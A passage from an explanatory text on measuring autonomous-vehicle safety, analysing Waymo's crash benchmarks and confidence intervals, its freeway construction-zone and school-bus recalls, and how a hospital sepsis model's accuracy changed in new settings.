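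A larger fleet can also fail in ways that a small one can't, even on the same roads with the same software. In the blackout example, the helpers could easily have kept up with about 20 requests a minute from a pilot of 100 taxis, but not with the requests from the full fleet of 1,000. On 2 October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures to the UN rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A company could test such a plan before each expansion by simulating a blackout with the planned number of taxis.

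## Reading a deployment record: the crash data of driverless cars

Once a fleet carries passengers, its crash record can test the claims in its safety case. Waymo has by far the largest public record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Compared with the human benchmark rate, Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone and 82% fewer that injured anyone. Both figures include crashes that other drivers caused.

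Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and federal rules require it to report their crashes. It is harder to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed over the same miles.

### From crash reports to a comparison

Crash reports for driverless cars have to be filtered before they can be compared with police records of human drivers' crashes. Until June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, while people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted 372 crashes involving driverless Waymo cars over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The study then assessed whether a reasonable person would have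 reported each Waymo crash to the police, and the answer was yes or maybe for 64 of them. Counting only those, Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate.

Waymo avoids most of these judgements by comparing only crashes with an injury or an inflated airbag. It builds the human benchmark in four steps:

1. Count crashed vehicles, not crashes. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one. A fleet's record includes every crash that any of its cars is in, so only the second figure is comparable.
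2. Take the human crashes and mileage from the counties where Waymo operates, for passenger vehicles on surface streets only.
3. Weight each part of the county by how much Waymo drives there.
4. For injury crashes, add the ones that nobody reported to the police. A federal estimate puts these at 32% of the total, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

The third step can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving in the centre. Their average is three per million. If driverless taxis do three-quarters of their driving in the centre, the human average for the same mix of streets is five. A taxi rate of one injury crash per million miles is then 80% below the human average, rather than the 67% found without the adjustment.

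To match police data, Waymo also leaves out crashes in which its car was properly parked or was not touched. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes a pile-up behind a Waymo taxi that stopped suddenly and was not hit.

### How far the benchmark could move the result

Waymo's injury crash rate is 0.67 per million miles, and its benchmark is 3.77. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 expected at the benchmark rate, a reduction of 82%. Without the benchmark's correction for unreported crashes, the expected number falls to 696 and the reduction to 74%. In September 2026, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. That number is the difference between 1,023 and 182. Without the correction it would be about 514, so "at least" is too strong.

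The location weighting is harder to check, but Teoh and colleagues published human injury rates for four of the same areas without it:

| Area | IIHS human rate per million miles | After the 47% correction | Waymo's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two sources' figures are almost identical for Phoenix and Los Angeles, but Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 3.6 times as high as the corrected IIHS figure. Location probably explains most of the gap. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area around San Francisco, while Waymo gives most weight to the places where its cars drive most. Crashes are more common in dense parts of a city.

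Using the lower San Francisco figure would cut the reduction there from 90% to 64%, and the overall reduction from 82% to about 71%. This probably understates the reduction, because it compares taxis in the centre with drivers in the suburbs. More than half of Waymo's expected injury crashes come from San Francisco, so the overall percentage depends heavily on that city's benchmark. The finding that the cars injure people less often than human drivers holds with either figure.

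The benchmark may also be slightly out of date. The files Waymo (2025) released used human data from 2022, and American driving has become safer since then. If human drivers now have 20% fewer serious crashes, the 95% reduction becomes about 94%.

### Three serious crashes

The 95% figure rests on very few crashes. Waymo gives the reduction as 94.82%, or 55 fewer crashes. If *E* is the expected number and *A* the actual number, then *E* − *A* = 55 and *A*/*E* = 0.0518, so *E* is about 58 and *A* is 3. The percentages for individual cities imply the same total, with one serious crash in Phoenix, two in San Francisco and none elsewhere. Waymo's downloadable files list each crash with its federal report number, so outsiders can trace all three crashes.

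A fleet with a slightly different true rate could easily have had three crashes by luck. The exact Poisson interval contains every expected number that is reasonably compatible with a count of three. Its upper end is the value *U* at which three or fewer crashes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

e^(−*U*) × (1 + *U* + *U*²/2 + *U*³/6) = 0.025,

which gives *U* = 8.77. The lower end, at which three or more crashes would happen 2.5% of the time, is 0.62. Dividing both by 58 gives between 1% and 15% of the human rate, so the reduction is somewhere between 85% and 99%.

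The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objects that Waymo has driven only a tiny fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, according to The Verge Today (2026). This doesn't weaken the result, because almost all the random error comes from Waymo's three crashes. The interval would be the same if Americans drove ten times as far.

The count has not changed for some time:

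| Data to | Rider-only miles | Reported reduction | Implied serious crashes | Implied human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170 million | 92% | 3 | 38 |
| March 2026 | 220 million | 94% | 3 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 271 million | 95% | 3 | 58 |

The first row comes from an earlier edition of Waymo's statistics and the second from Waymo (2026). Waymo's cars apparently had no serious crashes in the first half of 2026, while human drivers would have had about 20 over the same distance. At the rate in the first row, the chance of no serious crashes over that distance is about 21%, so the result isn't suspicious. But Waymo takes injury severity from police reports, and it marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. Recent crashes are presumably the most likely to lack a report. If three such cases turned out to be serious, the total would be six and the reduction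 about 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says its record is still too short to analyse deaths separately, but the IIHS data allow a rough check. On surface streets in the same areas, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 0.022 per million miles. This is about twice the national death rate, because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out motorways, which are safer per mile. At that rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's total distance.

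The three serious crashes may include deaths, since the category covers both. Here is what each possible number would show:

| Fatal crashes | 95% interval for Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| 0 | at least 39% lower |
| 1 | between 7% and more than 99% lower |
| 2 | between 96% lower and 20% higher |
| 3 | between 90% lower and 46% higher |

Two fatal crashes would not settle the question. Even a fleet 80% safer than human drivers would be expected to have about 1.2 fatal crashes over this distance, and the chance of two or more would be 34%.

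Waymo offers indirect evidence instead. It simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and reports that the software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes it plausible that the software would reduce deaths. But the simulation covered only situations in which human drivers had fatal crashes, so it can't show how often the software would cause one in situations that human drivers handle well.

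### Which crashes the cars avoid

Waymo sorts crashes into eleven types. These are the largest groups of injury crashes:

| Type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
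| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Secondary, after an earlier crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The cars do best where a driver can prevent the crash without relying on other drivers, by keeping to the speed limit or noticing a red light. Front-to-rear crashes are only half as frequent as with human drivers, and they make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes.

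In most of these crashes, someone else seems to have hit the Waymo car. In the two-vehicle IIHS cases, a Waymo car rear-ended another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Waymo cars were rear-ended 13 times, which is 40% below the rate for human drivers, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher.

If driverless cars often braked when the people behind them didn't expect it, they should be hit from behind more often than human drivers are, and the data show no sign of that. But the cars might be hit even less often if they never braked unexpectedly, and the crash counts can't rule that out.

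*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types without using mileage, so it can include every company that files federal reports. If the rate of one crash type falls more steeply than the overall crash rate, that type becomes a smaller share of all crashes. For intersection and single-vehicle crashes, the shares differ in the same direction as Waymo's rates. The method can't show whether a company's cars crash often, because a fleet could have ten times as many crashes of every type as another and still have the same mix.

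The counts also don't show who was to blame. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in another five. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes from several months and judged the company most clearly at fault in one where a wheel came off, which was a mechanical failure rather than a driving error. Both reviews rely largely on companies' own reports, so their judgments of fault deserve less weight than the crash totals.

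### Who did the counting

Waymo employees developed the method and wrote most of the studies. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023), whose seven authors all had Waymo addresses, set out the method and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmarks. The same team's peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and broke it down by crash type. According to Waymo's summary, there were 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists, 82% fewer involving motorcyclists and 96% fewer at intersections. The figures are now 93%, 86%, 82% and 96%, based on nearly five times the mileage.

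Quartz (2026) reports calls for more independent evaluation, since much of the data comes from Waymo. Waymo replies that the crash reports are public, that the law requires it to file them, and that anyone can rerun the calculation from its files. Teoh and colleagues provide a partial independent check. They chose their own cases and benchmark, and found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is partly luck, because the injury rates they calculated for both the cars and the human drivers are less than half of those Waymo calculated. Still, the agreement makes it unlikely that the result comes from one convenient definition.

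The mileage still comes only from Waymo. If Waymo had overstated it by a fifth, the reduction in injury crashes would be 79%. Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for its cars to be in injury crashes as often as human drivers. Requiring companies to report mileage would easily resolve this uncertainty, and IIHS recommends it.

### Empty cars and drunk drivers

A driverless taxi on its way to pick up a customer has no occupants who could be injured. The Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 IIHS crashes, and 81% of those crashes damaged only property, compared with 55% when someone was on board. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone involved, including people outside its cars. It also says that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an inflated airbag fell by 82%, the same drop as for injury crashes.

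In the IIHS data, if the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' crashes, there would have been about 39% more injury crashes, and the reduction would have been about 74% instead of 81%. So empty cars explain a little of the gap. Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk can be a real benefit, unless the taxis add traffic. Based on Waymo's own injury rates, the benefit would disappear only if fewer than about 18% of the taxis' miles replaced human driving.

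The benchmark also includes impaired and distracted drivers. Waymo defends this as the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are. It has studied a "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" driver in simulation, but can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

Suppose, using invented shares, that impaired and distracted drivers do 10% of the driving and have half of the serious crashes. Everyone else would then have 32 serious crashes over Waymo's distance instead of 58. Three crashes would still be a 91% reduction, with an interval from 73% to 98%. Under these assumptions, the cars would probably have fewer serious crashes than sober, attentive drivers too, but this has not been measured.

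### Software versions and remote staff

The 271.3 million miles cover many versions of the software, so the average crash rate may not hold for the version a given passenger rides with. Waymo says that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent driving dominates the record. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026. Combining the versions is also less of a concern because the reduction in injury crashes has changed little, from 80% at 7.1 million miles to 82% at 271.3 million.

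A large pooled record can still hide a bad update. If one version had injured people twice as often as human drivers over two million miles, it would have added about 14 injury crashes to the 182, and the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 81%. The company would need to track each version separately to notice.

Remote staff assist Waymo's cars, and Waymo says an outside audit found that its remote operation conforms to good industry practice. The crash count includes any crashes that followed the staff's help, so the record is a fair measure of the whole service. It does not show how the cars would do with fewer helpers per car, or with helpers as overloaded as they were during the San Francisco blackout.

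### Insurance claims

Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re also compared the cars with human drivers using insurance claims instead of crash reports. A third-party liability claim is a request for the car's insurer to pay for someone else's loss. That person has a reason to file one regardless of what the car's operator reports, and claims are rarer when the other driver was clearly at fault.

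Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury, according to Coverager's *Waymo releases new study with Swiss Re*. The human baseline came from over 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles* gives the reductions as 88% for property damage and 92% for injury, which implies that human drivers would have had roughly 75 property damage claims and 25 injury claims over the same distance. The injury estimate is imprecise because it rests on only two claims, and its exact confidence interval runs from about 71% to 99%.

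The study also addresses the complaint that Waymo's new cars have an unfair advantage over old ones. Against cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, many with automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86% and 90% (Waymo, 2024), so newer cars explain very little of the difference. Waymo took part in the study, so this is still not independent evidence, but it would be hard for the same mistake to affect both police-report benchmarks and insurance claims.

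### Companies that publish less

No other company's record supports a comparison like this. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says that only Waymo publishes its driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues found 10 crashes of police-reportable severity involving cars from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, between 2021 and 2024. That count can't be judged without Zoox's mileage, since it would be an excellent record over 20 million miles but a poor one over one million. None of the crashes recorded as driverless in the study involved Zoox, so most or all of the ten involved cars with a person on board.

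Crash counts without mileage also mislead about trends. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but crashes per million miles were falling.

Tesla has two records, and outsiders cannot use either to judge how safely its software drives alone. Owners supervise the driver-assistance system in their own cars, so its crash figures measure the owner and the software together. Owners also choose when to switch the system on, and if they mostly use it on motorways, a comparison with all driving makes it look safer than it is. Tesla's robotaxis are closer to Waymo's service, but without published driverless mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from their crash reports. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab, a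 car built for driverless use, one day after its launch in Austin.

Tesla advertises miles between crashes, a unit that makes comparisons harder. In an example that Waymo's documentation quotes from a checklist for crash-comparison studies, one system goes a million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

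Chinese robotaxis fall outside the US reporting rules, so these records can't give a crash rate for Baidu or its competitors. The mass stoppage in Wuhan shows that many of Baidu's cars can fail at once, but not how often they hurt people.

California's *disengagement reports* are an older source. A disengagement happens when a test car's software gives up control or the test driver takes over for safety. Companies testing in the state report their disengagements each year, and journalists used to rank the companies by miles per disengagement. Suppose two companies run identical software that makes a worrying move every 1,000 miles. One tells its drivers to take over at once, and the other tells them to wait unless a crash is imminent, which is true of one worrying move in 50. The first company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement and the second reports 50,000, although the first is testing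 more safely. A company can also improve its score by driving the same easy roads every day. The reports are useful to engineers who know what happened each time, but the ranking is nearly worthless as a measure of safety.

Crash records from test cars have a similar problem. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) lists 63 crashes over 4.1 million miles of Waymo's testing between 2015 and 2019, or 15 per million miles. The IIHS figure for driverless cars is about one-twelfth of that, at 1.28, but much of the apparent progress comes from its leaving out minor contacts.

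### When one crash outweighs the mileage

In 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors company, and the Cruise car dragged her. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the companies' programmes.

One reason is that a single disaster counts for more when a fleet has driven few miles. At the human death rate, a hypothetical test fleet that had driven five million miles would have about a 5% chance of having killed anyone. A death in such a fleet is therefore fairly strong evidence that something is wrong, while one death in several hundred million miles is not. There was also little public data on Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) drew on reports covering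 about three-quarters of a million driverless miles for Cruise in San Francisco and about a million for Waymo. In those reports, Cruise's cars crashed more often per mile.

The other reason is that a single crash can reveal a fault in a whole fleet. In a table of crashes, the Cruise case is one serious injury that began with somebody else's mistake. But it also showed that the car could keep moving with a person caught underneath, and every other car with the same software might do the same. If the same thing happened to Waymo, its serious crashes would rise from three to four and its reduction would fall from 95% to 93%. A regulator would still be right to keep the cars off the road until engineers had found the cause.

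The collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 was much less severe. A Waymo car struck a nine-year-old child in a school zone, causing minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board, which recommends safety improvements after accidents, opened an investigation. Teoh and colleagues, writing in July, mention the investigation but no findings about the cause.

The collision adds one to a small total, since Waymo reports seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93. Investigators can also examine whether the car should have been going more slowly, which the total doesn't show. Suppose a child runs out ten metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard, at 8 metres per second squared. At 25 miles an hour, the car hits the child at about 16, but at 15 miles an hour it stops with nearly four metres to spare. A car could therefore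 react faster than any human driver and still be at fault for its speed outside a school, where a careful driver expects children to run into the road.

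## Extending a record to new roads and new software

A crash record comes from particular roads and software versions. If the company with a thousand taxis wants to send them onto motorways or update their software, it has to work out how much of its record still applies.

### The transfer formula

The expected failure rate in a new setting is

new rate = Σ N(*s*) · r(*s*),

where the sum runs over every kind of situation *s*, N(*s*) is how often that kind comes up per million miles in the new setting, and r(*s*) is the chance that the car fails each time. Moving to new roads changes N, and updating the software changes r.

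Suppose the taxis' injury crashes all come from three kinds of situation. (The numbers are invented.)

| Situation | Chance of an injury crash each time | City: times per million miles | City: injury crashes | Motorway: times per million miles | Motorway: injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another car crosses or merges | 1 in 10 million | 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| A pedestrian steps into the road | 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.005 |
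| The car ahead brakes hard | 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Total | | | 1.0 | | 2.0 |

The taxis' forecast injury rate per mile is twice as high on the motorway, even though the software is the same and there are almost no pedestrians. The forecast is optimistic because it assumes that hard braking is equally dangerous at any speed. A car needs nine times as much distance to brake at 60 miles an hour as at 20, so it would be safer to treat hard braking on a motorway as a separate situation.

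The motorway also has lanes closed with cones. The taxis met none in the city, but they will meet 50 per million miles on the motorway. A car that fails with probability *r* at each closure gets through *k* closures unharmed with probability (1 − *r*)ᵏ. When *k* is zero, this equals 1 for every *r*, so the city record is equally likely whether the car always crashes at closures or never does. The motorway total could be anywhere from 2 to 52 injury crashes per million miles, and another billion miles in the city would not narrow that range.

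The taxis have to be tested on closures to measure how safely they handle them. To show with 95% confidence that closures add at most 0.1 injury crashes per million miles, the taxis must drive through about 1,500 closures without an injury. That takes 30 million miles of ordinary motorway driving, or far fewer if testers look for roadworks. Engineers may have good reason to expect success, for instance because the taxis already avoid cones around potholes, but they would be predicting *r*, not measuring it.

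### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo started carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. The service began in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Five months later the cars began driving into roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, describes 13 such incidents. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area entered lanes under construction by driving between the cones. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had prioritised avoiding another hazard, or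 both. A passenger in one of the May incidents told CBS News that the car sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and then recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles that could use freeways without a driver. The remedy was a software update that made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones priority over other hazards and slowed a car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Every recalled car had the update by 29 June. Public freeway rides returned on 29 July, first in Phoenix, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

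In the autumn, more cars entered closed lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a car site's summary of a later filing, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

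California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The DMV called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, and said earlier corrective actions had not prevented the new incidents. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every city the same day but continued testing with specialists at the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over closed freeway lanes. It was still developing the remedy a day later, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

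"Construction zone" turned out to cover several situations with different failure rates. Better information about planned closures could help a car at a closed ramp in Phoenix, but it would not necessarily keep one from driving between cones in California. The police traffic break may have had neither signs nor cones. A company that treats these situations as one line in the formula can fix one and think it has fixed the rest.

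The counts of 13 and 11 can't show whether the June remedy lowered the failure rate, because that also depends on how many closures the cars passed correctly. The entries were also not independent. All 13 in the spring happened on three days, probably because when one car fails at a closure, the next car with the same software is likely to fail there too. For the same reason, a thousand clean trips past one set of cones are much weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand clean trips past different sets.

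### School buses and the August update

The freeway failures followed a move to new roads. Waymo attributes its school-bus failures to new software on streets where its cars already drove.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), another Waymo filing, describes how a release dated 20 August 2025 changed the effect of this existing feature by changing another part of the program, which predicted other road users' movements. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

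The release also came at the start of the school year. Few school buses run in the summer, so the preceding weeks of driving probably provided little evidence about them.

Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. It sent out a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

School districts had recorded more incidents. In an email to Waymo, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, NHTSA official Topka (2025) cited 19 documented by the Austin school district. Atlanta's schools had reported six since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Because the Atlanta count starts before the August release, the release may not explain all six.

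The violations continued after the fix. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists new violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that Atlanta's total had reached nine by late January.

The January case had a different cause. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children. It sent remote staff a message asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. A staff member in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past with the stop arms still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The software had stopped correctly, and a test of the software alone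 could have scored this encounter as a success, so evidence about the remedy has to cover the remote staff too.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from the filing because NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

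### How to tell whether a remedy worked

Engineers can test a fix by applying the zero-failure formula to encounters instead of miles. If the old software failed once in 1,000 encounters, they need about 3,000 encounters without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower, and about 30,000 to show that it is ten times lower.

A remedy that halves the failure rate would still probably fail this test, because the cars would have only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 encounters without a failure.

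Waymo's fleet could collect this evidence quickly. Its safety chief said the cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. If "thousands" means 3,000, the test would take about a week of term time. But only encounters with buses that have their signals on should count, and someone has to check each recording. Traffic citations are a poor substitute because they depend on a camera catching the car and the police sending a ticket.

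Staged tests gather evidence more slowly than they seem to. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for four hours, and Waymo brought two cars. If each car had met a bus once a minute, the session would have produced 480 encounters. Software that still failed once in 1,000 encounters would have had a 62% chance of passing all of them. A parking lot may also lack the traffic that led a car to calculate that it was in the way.

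The Austin figures give a rough idea of what the November fix achieved. The district counted 19 violations in about 13 school weeks up to late November, and five more in the next five or so weeks, up to mid-January. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week to 1, but with only five violations in the second period, the data fit anything from a drop of nearly 80% to an increase. The district had earlier complained that five violations followed Waymo's letter of 5 November, but this is weaker evidence because the last cars didn't get the fix until 17 November. Koopman judges in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem. The continued violations support that, even if the fix prevented others.

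The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though NHTSA found that most of them came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If cars had passed ten buses a month for two months before the fix and three a month for eight school months after it, there would be 20 incidents before and 24 after, although the monthly rate had fallen by 70%.

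If true, Waymo's reply is also stronger evidence than it may sound. There were about 20 school weeks between the start of April and early November, excluding the summer. At one citation a week, the chance of none in that period is about one in 500 million. By the zero-failure formula, the rate is below about one every seven weeks. Both figures assume that the district kept checking its cameras and issuing tickets as before, and nobody outside Waymo appears to have confirmed the claim. Even if the claim is right, later updates may be the reason, since a car passed another Austin bus on 25 March, four months after the original fix, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

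Human drivers break this law often. Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations for passing its buses that school year, compared with 24 to Waymo. A police official responded that about 98% of people who received one citation did not receive a second. Judging Waymo by repeat violations puts it at a disadvantage, because its fleet meets far more buses than any one person does. But all the cars run the same software, so it is reasonable to expect Waymo to correct the whole fleet after one clear violation. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

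### Why the crash rate stayed low

None of this contradicts Waymo's overall record. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo has 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The freeway incidents in the November recall caused no collisions, so they added nothing to the crash count, which reflects a hazard of this kind only after it causes a collision.

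Luck could easily explain the absence of collisions. If one closed-lane entry in 20 injured somebody, there would be a 57% chance of no injuries in 11 entries. At 95% confidence, the 11 entries alone are consistent with an injury rate as high as about one per four entries.

Several more injury crashes in construction zones would barely change the average. Waymo's cars drive about 200 million miles and have about 134 injury crashes a year. Five more would leave the reduction in injury crashes at 82% after rounding. The risk would fall mostly on road workers, who may never ride in the cars, just as the risk falls on children when the cars pass school buses.

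The DMV's ban is therefore compatible with the crash statistics. The department was judging whether one known behaviour was acceptable on one type of road, and the behaviour had recurred after a remedy. The case for the ban seems strong, since waiting for the crash rate to rise would have meant waiting for cars to hit people. The ban might injure more people overall by moving trips to surface streets or to human drivers, but estimating this effect requires the cars' freeway injury rate, including in construction zones, which is uncertain.

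Waymo's other November recall followed a collision. A car stopped when an officer directing traffic signalled it to, then drove forward and hit a vehicle after other traffic hid the officer. Like the Cruise crash, this counts as only one collision in a crash table, although any car with that software might stop obeying an officer it could no longer see.

### A sepsis model in new hospitals

Hospitals face the same problem when they buy a model trained on other hospitals' patients. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic patient records, sells a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed it with records from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital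 stays at the University of Michigan.

Researchers in Michigan calculated how often Epic's sepsis model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. Random scores would do so 50% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. That is a fair objection to the Michigan result, but it also means that the developer's figures don't automatically apply to a new hospital.

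The mix of patients affects how useful an alert is even if the model's error rates stay the same. In Michigan, 7% of patients had sepsis and about one alert in eight was correct. If only 1% of patients on a ward had sepsis, only about one alert in 50 would be correct at the same error rates.

Lyons and colleagues (2023) later tested the model in nine hospitals in one network and found that the share of patients it ranked correctly ranged from 55% to 73%. Conditions can also change within a hospital over time. Another 2021 study led by Wong found that when Covid-19 arrived, daily alerts across 24 American hospitals rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%.

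*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports that Epic's sepsis model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, but only 53% when they counted scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, so a hospital whose doctors order tests later could get worse warnings from the same software. Epic has since released a version that hospitals can train on their own data.

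### When to collect fresh evidence

The transfer formula gives a procedure that a company or regulator can follow before approving an update or a new domain:

1. List the kinds of situation in the new setting and estimate how often each occurs, using sources other than the fleet's own record. Road agencies know where lanes will close, and school districts know where buses stop. Divide a situation into several if the car could fail in it for different reasons.
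2. Count how many times the system has met each one, with the software, speeds and remote staff it will have in service. Count different places separately, and don't treat repeated trips past one closure as independent.
3. Calculate an upper bound for each situation. With *k* encounters and no failures, the bound on its contribution is 3/*k* times its frequency. With no encounters, the bound is the frequency itself. To be 95% confident of all the bounds together, replace the 3 with a larger number, such as 4.4 for four situations.
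4. Add up the bounds and compare the total with the target. If it is too high, collect fresh evidence on the situations that contribute most. In the motorway example, closed lanes come first, because they could add 50 injury crashes per million miles to a total of 2.
5. Before an update, run the new software on recordings of old encounters and look for changed decisions. Where a decision changes, or where engineers have changed a component that the decision depends on, start that count again from zero. The August release changed how the cars predicted other road users, so the count for school buses should have restarted along with many others.
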